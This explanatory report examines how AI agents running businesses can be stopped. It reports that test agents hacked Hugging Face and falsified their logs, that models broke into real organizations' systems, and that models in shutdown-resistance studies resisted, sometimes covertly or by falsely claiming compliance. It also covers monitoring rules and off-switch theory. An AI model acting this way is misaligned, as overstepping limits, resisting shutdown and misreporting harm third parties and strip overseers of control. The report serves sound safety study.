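A few agents refused to take part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% soon joined. Relying on dissenting agents to prevent misconduct would have failed here, though a dissenting agent that could contact a human might have been very useful.

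### How far the case applies to an agent-run business

These agents used their developer's computers and had no business, income, expenses or savings. OpenAI could therefore end the runs without the cooperation of a host or bank. The incident is evidence about the first steps in stopping agents, which are noticing misconduct and deciding to act. It does not show whether agents could fund themselves or survive the loss of their suppliers.

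The models were running with reduced safeguards, so their behavior is less typical of commercial agents. In a test OpenAI built afterward, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. The web-design firm would have similar protection if it bought access to a model from a company that applies such safeguards, but it might not if it ran an open-weight model.

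In another respect, the comparison makes the web-design firm look safer than it is. OpenAI had security staff on call and complete access to its agents' reasoning, and it still missed the attack. One human sponsor who glances at the accounts once a week would be much less likely to spot something similar.

Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that they had not, because they cheated at a task somebody had given them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word was fair because the behavior was so far from what OpenAI intended. The distinction matters less to whoever has to stop the agents, since Hugging Face had to lock them out either way. Agents that are only trying to pass a test may also be harder to suspect.

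The evidence also has gaps. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Greenblatt was only half joking when he called the effort a "slop-vestigation". OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to July 13, so there is no independent account of the later intrusion into its own systems.

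The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it handed over. Either way, a monitor that reads only an agent's record of its actions could miss misconduct that the agent has learned to hide.

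### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' chain of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem, but had not been running it on the tests in question. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

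Under the new rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. In June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert had counted as severe. On July 19 a half-hour limit would have required a pause by 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that the rule would have applied, although it covers alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors and the alert that day came from a separate security tool.

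OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to end the runs. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its review tools on this kind of behavior, so a different kind of misconduct might take longer to detect. The estimate also doesn't cover whether people would have acted on the alert. In June, people were alerted two weeks before the breach, and this did not prevent it.

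The method depends on the chain of thought showing fairly accurately what a model is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, in which the chain of thought was not always accurate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

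Even if everyone meets both deadlines, an hour can pass between the first concerning sign and the pause. The web-design firm would take 24,000 actions in that time. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the people it pages do not respond, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. It is also building a tool to find and halt all tests of a given type across the company, which might have shortened the search that lasted until July 29.

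OpenAI is also specifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. Approving restarts deserves as much attention as the power to stop. The attack on Hugging Face might not have happened if someone had been required to explain the message board before the tests resumed on July 7.

These rules make false alarms more disruptive. Pausing a test loses some computing time, but OpenAI also halted some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after that. If most alerts turn out to be false, tired responders may start to dismiss them quickly, and the rule would no longer protect anyone. Cotra, one of the independent investigators, told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Monitoring could also become less reliable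 if more capable agents get better at disguising misconduct as ordinary work.

### Incidents that only a search revealed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, the models broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents. The models had been instructed to attack a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

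The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on July 24, a day after it started looking. Neither of the two affected organizations Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. A single run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an hourly monitor would have had many chances to raise an alarm.

One of the models had uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's automatic security removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Like Hugging Face, PyPI acted without knowing who was responsible. Outside services can therefore stop part of an agent's activity before its owner knows something is wrong, though here the model had already used credentials stolen from one company to get further into that company's systems.

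Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others as severe.

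The seven runs found among 481 million transcripts are a poor basis for estimating how often runs go wrong, because most of those transcripts came from settings where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The smaller group of 141,006 gives a fairer rate. The larger search is more useful for showing how much work detection takes. Its first filter flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for every run that mattered, far too many for people to read, so another model had to do most of the reviewing.

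That model can be fooled. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the ones that review a model's reasoning afterward caught every case except the PyPI one. In that case, Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which persuaded the monitor that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught this kind of behavior reliably, and they can also stop an action before it happens, which a later review cannot do.

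On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed problems in its own tests. According to 80,000 Hours, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. IST reports 17 actions, 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer recognized the attempt and refused.

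The institute's figure of ten runs in 122, about 8%, can't be compared with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because the institute deliberately allowed its agents to use the internet and counted more than successful break-ins. Neither figure is an estimate of how often commercial agents misbehave. IST notes that in the incidents at all three organizations, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a way onto the internet. A small business that runs an open-weight model without supervision could easily meet all three conditions.

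### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied a much wider range of cases, starting with about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident using rules Perez had set beforehand. Perez kept 1,213 incidents and found no stop in about 80% of them.

Perez examined cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, and asked what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. For physical harms and for agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity. More autonomous systems therefore seem to need better engineering as well as better law, which supports Perez's proposal to require companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent.

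The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit either explanation well. OpenAI had the authority and the means to end the runs, but the people who could have decided to do so didn't recognize what was happening. Hugging Face recognized the attack but had no control over the computers it came from. It is also unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have helped, because the bill excludes events within structured testing, and the attack began in a test but then escaped it.

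The 80% figure is also uncertain. Two language models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different training. Whether somebody could have stopped a system is often a matter of judgment, and a press report may omit the details needed to decide. Some harms, such as the spread of a false statement, happen before anyone could intervene. Reported incidents are also a biased sample. If a sponsor notices a bad invoice and shuts the agent down before it sends another, the case will probably never enter a database, so people may stop harmful systems considerably more often than one time in five.

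## Whether the agents let themselves be stopped

When someone notices misconduct and orders a stop, the agents may obey the order, ignore it, or have already made sure it never reaches them. When a model prevents or delays its own shutdown, researchers call it shutdown resistance. Even without a survival instinct, an agent with almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish the task afterward.

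### When an agent gains by leaving the switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which an agent does better by letting a human stop it. A robot's goal is to do what its human wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action, and it can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to press the off switch.

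Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a human who always judges correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the off switch alone, even though it thinks its action is probably good.

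Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting beats acting at once only when e is below 0.4. If the human does no better than a coin toss, waiting yields 1, so the robot should bypass the switch.

An agent that is certain of its goal has nothing to learn from the human. If it knows that an action is worth +10, acting yields 10 and waiting yields 10 × (1 − e), where e is the human's error rate, so waiting is worse unless the human never errs. For a less certain agent, whose confidence p that the action is good is at least one half, waiting is better only if e is below 1 − p. The human has to be wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 99% sure it is right about an invoice would not defer to a sponsor who misjudges one invoice in 50.

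An agent is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler turn it off. But the same reasoning could lead an overconfident agent to disable its off switch when people most need it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects on these grounds to designs in which a machine learns people's goals from their behavior. It argues that a stop button should work even if the programmers made large errors in the rest of the system, including the machine's initial beliefs. The paper recommends a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else, with code that people can rigorously check.

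Training can also make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often show raters two answers and make them pick the better one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who has to choose between options they can't compare will appear irrational, since they may choose differently the next time. A model trained on such choices would overestimate e and have less reason to defer. The paper suggests that developers stop assuming people can rank every pair of options.

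### Why a useful agent may interfere with its button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 whether an agent can do three things at once: shut down when somebody presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. His first theorem says that an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen without it, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what would happen afterward. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions behind this theorem:

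- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available
- if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C
- it would rather have a higher chance of the outcome it prefers
- swapping one outcome in a gamble for an equally good one makes no difference to it
- it plans by predicting what it would choose at each later step
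- it cares about results, and not about whether it tampered with the button to get them

Thornley's second theorem is that an agent with preferences fine-grained enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. The third is that the more weight an agent gives to the distant future, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button.

An agent can interfere with shutdown so mildly that nobody would see it as an attack on the off-switch. Suppose the web-design firm's lead agent expects a 20% chance that the sponsor will close the business after reading the monthly report, and leaving out a client's complaint would cut this to 5%. If the agent even slightly prefers that the business stay open, and the omission has no downside for the agent, the first theorem implies that it will leave the complaint out.

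Thorstad objects mainly to the last assumption. A dog may want to eat something disgusting off the pavement and still drop it when asked, because his preference changes with the request. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until a person tells it to stop, and then prefer to stop. An urgent order is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences should expect worse results from carrying on.

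Thorstad is concerned with AI that might cause an existential catastrophe, where an order to stop would be strong evidence of danger. A sponsor who closes a web-design firm out of boredom gives the agents no such evidence. In an ordinary business, the agents would have to stop mainly because they respect people's wishes, and developers have to train that respect into them.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar question whether training can make agents let themselves be stopped. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have done well in training. Under that assumption, most of the goals it could learn favor continuing when a new situation offers one way to shut down and many ways to continue. Thorstad replies that models don't learn this way, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen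 one. This reply is convincing when an order to stop resembles something from training, and experiments can show how close the resemblance must be for the trained behavior to carry over.

### Designs that would remove the incentive

Agents that learn by trial and error might learn to avoid being interrupted. For example, if a warehouse robot earns a point for each box and an operator stops it whenever it approaches the loading dock, the robot may learn to avoid the dock or the operator. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning, a common learning method, doesn't have this problem, and that a simple change fixes it in another method, Sarsa. Q-learning judges an action by the best thing the robot could do next, so it doesn't matter if the operator then makes it do something else. Sarsa judges an action by what the robot actually did next, including what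 the operator made it do.

The result depends on the robot exploring enough, and it covers only what the robot learns from past interruptions. An agent that reads about its planned shutdown in the sponsor's email can work out how to avoid it even if no one has ever interrupted it.

Thornley's own proposal deals with this kind of planning by training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried it in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The trained agents chose the game's length close to randomly and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. But Thorstad points out that an ordinary agent would always extend a game that offered more coins later, and that adding coins can make its advantage as large as one likes. In a business, an agent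 that doesn't care how long it runs might not renew its own hosting. Some sponsors would welcome that, but they would have to pay for the hosting themselves.

Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's preferences but rank them. In their proposal, the agent first compares its options on whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the job only to break ties. If designers instead made obeying a stop order worth 1,000 points, a job worth 1,001 points would justify ignoring the order, and a bigger bonus would only raise that threshold. The preference for obeying also has to depend on what the human said, so that an agent that hasn't been told to stop doesn't seek a stop order.

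They concede that a model would find this hard to learn from examples of people's choices. Strict priority also causes problems when an agent is uncertain. If avoiding even the slightest chance of missing a stop order outranks any amount of work, an agent might spend all day rechecking its messages. Designers could tell it to ignore very small risks, but that would bring back a trade-off between obedience and work.

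In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of shutting itself down. Designers would put the AI in a weak sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, inside a much stronger one, with a shutdown button between the two. An AI that can't reach the button pursues its secondary goal, such as answering questions. An AI capable enough to be dangerous can break out of the weak sandbox and press the button. Designers could, for example, set up a public website that shuts the AI down when it visits, which it would do immediately if it gained free access to the web.

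The web-design firm couldn't use that trigger, because its agents need the web for their work and would all shut down almost immediately. It would need a trigger based on something an escaping agent has to do and a working one doesn't, such as renting a server from an unapproved host. Conitzer also worries about what an AI might do before pressing the button, such as creating other AIs to make sure it stays off. Developers whose AI keeps shutting down may also restart it with the button harder to reach.

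### What models do when told to stop

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had a list of math problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it got around the script and kept solving problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown. The highest rate in any version of the test was 97%.

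Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut it to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, though Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown came before "literally any other instruction". Oddly, as Benavoli and colleagues note, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it came from the user. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from confusion about which instruction took priority, but a sponsor in a hurry may also give unclear instructions.

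*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in realistic workplace scenarios in which nobody asked for anything harmful. In scenarios with a threat of shutdown or restriction, the models took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, 15.8% of the time. This was below the average of 20.9% for all scenarios and the 26% for scenarios with a temptation to take a shortcut. The 15.8% can't be compared with Schlatter's 97% because it measures how often models took risky actions, not how often they refused to stop.

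Two experiments from late 2026 include newer models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests at various points in records of programming work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, models refused, postponed stopping or kept working in 0.8% of responses on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set, while the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7%.

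In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the request's signature and learned that it was genuine. Some models tried to finish their work first. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its token budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found far more resistance when agents were asked to act against themselves. In one of its 142 scenarios, a hospital pharmacy's agent discovers errors in its own dose checks and should file a safety report that will get it decommissioned. A simulated human leaves the decision to the agent and then says nothing more. Across 15 models, agents resisted in 26.4% of nearly 7,000 trials, and in 70% of those cases the necessary step never happened.

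Gemini 3.1 Pro was the worst of the 15 at 64%, yet Biyani and colleagues found that it failed to obey a signed stop request at most 1.1% of the time. The results probably differ because the requests did. Biyani and colleagues gave a direct order that needed only a one-word reply, while Zhang and colleagues' agents mostly had to carry out the step themselves, when permanent deletion would follow and nobody was checking. A low failure rate on direct orders is therefore weak evidence that an agent will close its own accounts when the sponsor leaves it to do so.

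Agents resisted most when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of trials. A sponsor relying on revocable credentials would make this request most often. The ranking is rough because some of the nine kinds of request had only two scenarios. Resistance was also hard to see. In 35% of the cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have done it already.

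### Whether resistance has declined

The most capable recent models mostly resist less. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 4% of trials, compared with 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol resisted almost as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon. When those two did resist, they nearly always objected openly or stalled, and they never hid what they were doing. Resistance also dropped from Schlatter's figures to Biyani and colleagues', but the tests differ too much to measure a trend. Schlatter's models, unlike Biyani and colleagues', could tamper with the shutdown script.

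Newer models don't always resist less, though. Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted in 61% of trials, more than its predecessor Haiku 4.5, and the older gpt-4o-mini resisted less often than ten of the other 14 models. Nearly half of Haiku 5.5's resistance was handing the decision back to the human, which a cautious sponsor might welcome. Still, a business with 40 agents might well give routine jobs to a small, cheap model and keep the expensive one for planning, so the agents that handle the accounts most might be the ones least likely to let themselves be stopped.

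Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 wrote in their reasoning that nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios were probably tests, but they still resisted in 29% and 48% of those trials, respectively. It is therefore unlikely that they were behaving well only because they suspected a test, but the results don't show what they would do in a real business.

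### Agents that stop for the wrong person

An agent can also be too willing to stop. In the case that Perez cites from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's name. For that study, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord, and some of the researchers tried to trick them. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, ran destructive commands and sometimes reported finishing jobs that they hadn't finished. An agent's report that it has shut down could also be false, so its owner has good reason to check the server.

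Biyani and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. They hid fake stop requests in files and search results that the agents read while working. They found that the models quickest to obey a real order were mostly the easiest to fool with a fake one. The figures below come from one of their sets of programming tasks.

| Model | Failed to obey a real stop it could verify | Failed to obey a real stop it couldn't verify | Obeyed a fake stop |
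|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 obeyed every request in the first column but appears disobedient in the middle one. An agent that can't check who is speaking must risk either ignoring its owner or obeying strangers, and Fable 5 mostly guarded against strangers. The signature removed most of that conflict. Qwen, by contrast, failed to obey more than a tenth of the requests even when it could have checked them, and it seldom checked.

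### Forty agents and one order

The more agents an organization has, the more likely it is that at least one will disobey a stop order. If each of the web-design firm's 40 agents independently obeys 99% of the time, all 40 obey only 67% of the time. At Qwen's rate of about 88%, the chance that all 40 obey is below 1%. The agents wouldn't be independent, though, because 40 copies of one model that receive the same message will tend to react alike, so the firm would more often see all of them stop or a whole group refuse.

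What a disobedient agent can do matters more. If it writes product descriptions, it is a nuisance, but if it holds the hosting password, it can restart the other 39. The remaining agents may also take over the work of those that are stopped. In July 2026, one agent took over a shared file after another went silent.

An agent may also obey a stop order that comes directly from the sponsor but ignore one relayed by another agent. Suppose the sponsor wrongly stops or allows something 10% of the time, and a lead agent reverses one in five of the decisions it relays. A junior agent then receives the wrong decision 26% of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). In the off-switch game, an agent that is 80% sure of its work would defer to the sponsor, whose 10% error rate is below its own 20% chance of error, but would ignore the same order from the lead agent, because 26% is above it. The lead agent may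 also not relay the order at all. When Zhang and colleagues' agents resisted shutting down a related agent, such as one of their own sub-agents, they actively intervened to prevent the shutdown 70% of the time. A sponsor should therefore send a stop order to each agent directly.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses a further problem with agents that learn. An agent may learn from an operator's interruptions of other agents, so a method that is safe for one agent may not be safe for a group. If the agents can detect when an operator interrupts one of them, they can exclude those moments from their learning.

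Agents running a business also have better reasons to resist than agents solving a list of math problems, because customers rely on the business. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of trials, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, even though telling the human about the notes would have been enough to save them. Agents blocked the necessary step less often when somebody else could take over the work, so a sponsor who has found another firm to look after the clients' websites may meet less resistance than one who closes the business overnight.

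The form of the shutdown also matters. Agents resisted and prevented the step in 24% of trials when they faced permanent deletion, but in only 12% when they faced restriction. The share was about 16% when the step would happen automatically unless the agent interfered. Agents objected more often in that case, but objecting didn't stop a scheduled job. This favors giving agents credentials that expire by default over asking agents to surrender them.

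### Whether external stops make consent unnecessary

Perez would say that the agents' attitude shouldn't matter, because a stop should depend on controls they can't reach. This is largely right for the firm as it stands, because if the sponsor closes the model account, all 40 agents stop, including any that would have refused.

An external stop works only if somebody decides to use it, and that person often learns about the business from its agents, so the sponsor could hold every password and still never see a reason to use them. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that talked its operator out of ever ordering a stop would get a perfect score on their test. When Zhang and colleagues had agents evaluate themselves or advise on whether they should be kept, 65% of those that resisted did so covertly, for example by submitting a biased recommendation.

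The sponsor also can't close accounts that nobody has told it about. An agent that accepts a stop could close its account with the second email service it signed up for, cancel Friday's newsletter and say which client's shop is halfway through a move to a new server. Without its help, someone has to reconstruct this from bills and logs while the clients wait. If the agent has already placed a copy of itself with another host, its cooperation may be the quickest way to find it, and perhaps the only way.

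Humans should rely on external controls to stop the organization. The agents' cooperation mostly affects how much of the organization the stop misses and how much damage it does. The more accounts and machines an organization has acquired for itself, the more its agents' honesty about them matters. A sponsor can test that honesty before any trouble arises by asking the agents every month for a list of accounts, copies and pending jobs and comparing it with the bank statement.

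## Whether a human sponsor holds real power and uses it

A monthly check of the agents' accounts works only if the sponsor is still around, understands the list and would act on what it shows. Software companies have started to build the sponsor's role into their products, and their documentation describes what a sponsor can do and what happens to the agents when the sponsor leaves.

### What a sponsor can do

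Microsoft requires a sponsor for every agent that gets an identity in Entra Agent ID, its system for managing agents' accounts and permissions inside a company. The sponsor is usually a manager or team leader who knows what the agent is for. Sponsors request access on the agent's behalf, decide whether the business still needs it, and can authorize a suspension during a security incident. A separate role, the owner, handles technical work such as changing settings and credentials, but a company may leave that role empty.

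A sponsor can disable an agent or delete it, though an owner or administrator can reverse the deletion. The sponsor can't turn the agent back on. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records a September 4 correction to Microsoft's documentation, which originally said that sponsors could. Making a stop easier than a restart is sensible, given how soon OpenAI's agents were back on the internet after their tests resumed in July. But a sponsor may put off disabling an agent at midnight, knowing that a mistaken stop will last until an administrator wakes up.

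The rules also allow sponsorship to be weak. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights. This means others can step in when a sponsor is on holiday or resigns, but 50 people who share responsibility for an agent may each assume that somebody else is watching it. When a program creates an agent with no person involved, the program has to name the sponsor. An agent that creates other agents could therefore pick the human who answers for them.

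An owner, unlike a sponsor, can be software, and owners can re-enable a disabled agent and change its sponsors. If the web-design firm let its lead agent control a software owner, the lead agent could re-enable the bookkeeping agent under a different sponsor after the original sponsor had disabled it. Companies have a good reason to use software owners, which can manage thousands of agents without manual work, but the agents shouldn't be able to control them.

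### When the sponsor leaves

When agents lose their sponsor, a system can let them carry on under someone else or let their access lapse. Microsoft's product does both, for different things. Microsoft says that when a sponsor leaves the company, responsibility for the agents passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, and the agents keep running. But another Microsoft page lists this transfer among the tasks that administrators configure, so a company should check that it happens.

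Under this default, someone is always formally responsible. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that no one is told about the transfer unless the company also sets up notifications. The agent keeps all its permissions, and "no human actively knows they are now responsible".

When an administrator grants an agent access with an end date, the system notifies the sponsor as that date approaches. The sponsor can request an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the access lapses automatically.

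Suppose the web-design firm's agents have access for 90 days at a time, and the sponsor dies. The agents will keep working for 45 more days on average, and at most 90. If their access had no end date, they could continue until a payment failed. Passing responsibility to the sponsor's manager wouldn't help, because the sponsor of such a small business doesn't have one.

Automatic lapse can also cause problems. If a sponsor spends a month in the hospital and misses one email, all 40 agents could stop, leaving the clients' shops unattended. It is probably best to combine the two defaults, so that a successor is notified and takes over responsibility, but the agents' access still ends unless the successor confirms it within a short grace period. At 15 minutes per agent, confirming all 40 would take ten hours every quarter. A sponsor who renews them all with one click shows only that a living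 person is there, though an agent's heartbeat doesn't show even that.

Microsoft is testing policies of this kind. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to the company's documentation, lists optional rules that require sponsors to reconfirm agents periodically or require agents to have a minimum number of sponsors. Another rule notifies owners when an agent has been idle for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. This removes forgotten agents, but not an agent that has lost its sponsor and still works every day.

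### Agents that outlive their owners

An agent that operates on a blockchain and holds its own money isn't covered by any employer's directory. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes three ways such an agent can be left with no owner controlling it: the owner dies, the owner loses the key that controls the agent, or the owner is an organization run by token-holders' votes and its members stop voting. The agent, which the paper calls "feral", keeps running, but nobody checks whether it still does what the owner wanted.

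In the paper's fictional standard, the owner's named heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property. The agent keeps trading throughout. An heir might not want the agent, and the standard doesn't settle whether they may refuse it. A valuable agent that changes hands automatically when its owner dies also gives someone a motive for murder. Each safeguard against false death reports adds another registrar or court, which blockchains are supposed to make unnecessary.

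This is speculation, and it doesn't show how often agents will lose their owners. But people do die without passing on their keys, and a developer can prepare for that more simply than the fictional standard does. The developer could write the agent to stop spending unless its owner signs a message every 90 days. This wouldn't require a registry of deaths, although a thief with the owner's key could keep signing. The developer would have to include the rule before launch, since nobody may be able to add it afterward.

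### Companies without human members

In articles published in 2014 and 2015, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already allow a limited liability company (LLC) with no human members. A person would form the company as its only member and sign an operating agreement that commits the company to carry out a piece of software's decisions. The person would then transfer assets to the company and withdraw. The software would have no legal rights of its own, but it would control a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue.

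The main legal objection is that an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member under the model law that many states follow. Bayern thought the operating agreement could override this rule because the statute doesn't list it among the rules that an agreement can't change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of autonomous systems, replied in 2018 that this reading defeats the purpose of the statute and that courts would probably reject it. Bayern has also suggested having two companies own each other, so that neither is ever without a member. It is uncertain whether a court would accept either arrangement.

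An American company must also name an individual to get a federal tax number, and banks generally have to identify a person who controls the company before opening an account. The founder could satisfy both requirements and then withdraw, though the bank might close the account once it noticed.

If the web-design firm's sponsor did this and handed the passwords to the agents, the cloud company could still shut down the server, and the state could still dissolve the company. But the firm would lose its quickest stop point, and a customer who received a false invoice would have nobody to complain to. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), says that the law has treated things other than people as legal persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. They have always acted through human officeholders, whom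 a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. A company without members would still be a legal person but would have no such officeholder.

Laws against AI personhood, which Idaho, North Dakota and Utah adopted between 2022 and 2024, don't close this gap, because in Bayern's scheme the company is the legal person and the AI needs no legal status. Laws that require a human in a particular position are more useful. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be human, and a British company needs at least one human director. But an American LLC needs no directors, which is why Bayern chose that form. The EU AI Act also requires businesses that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the web-design firm doesn't use such systems.

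### Delaware's proposal and agent registries

Delaware may create a new type of legal entity, the "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would manage from day to day. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) set out the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which is leading the state's work with industry on the plan.

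Each company would have a single member, who would have to provide enough capital. The company would keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is part of a test. Officials could suspend it, revoke its authorization or ask a court to dissolve it. The program would end after 30 months. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail and that, without the program, the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

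The plan gives officials formal powers that they don't have over an ordinary LLC run by agents. The single member is a weaker safeguard. The member can be another company, so a court might have to trace several owners before it reached a person. The member also isn't liable for the company's debts unless they provided too little capital or used the company to commit fraud or willfully break the law. A member who has paid in the required capital therefore has little more to lose if nobody watches the agent.

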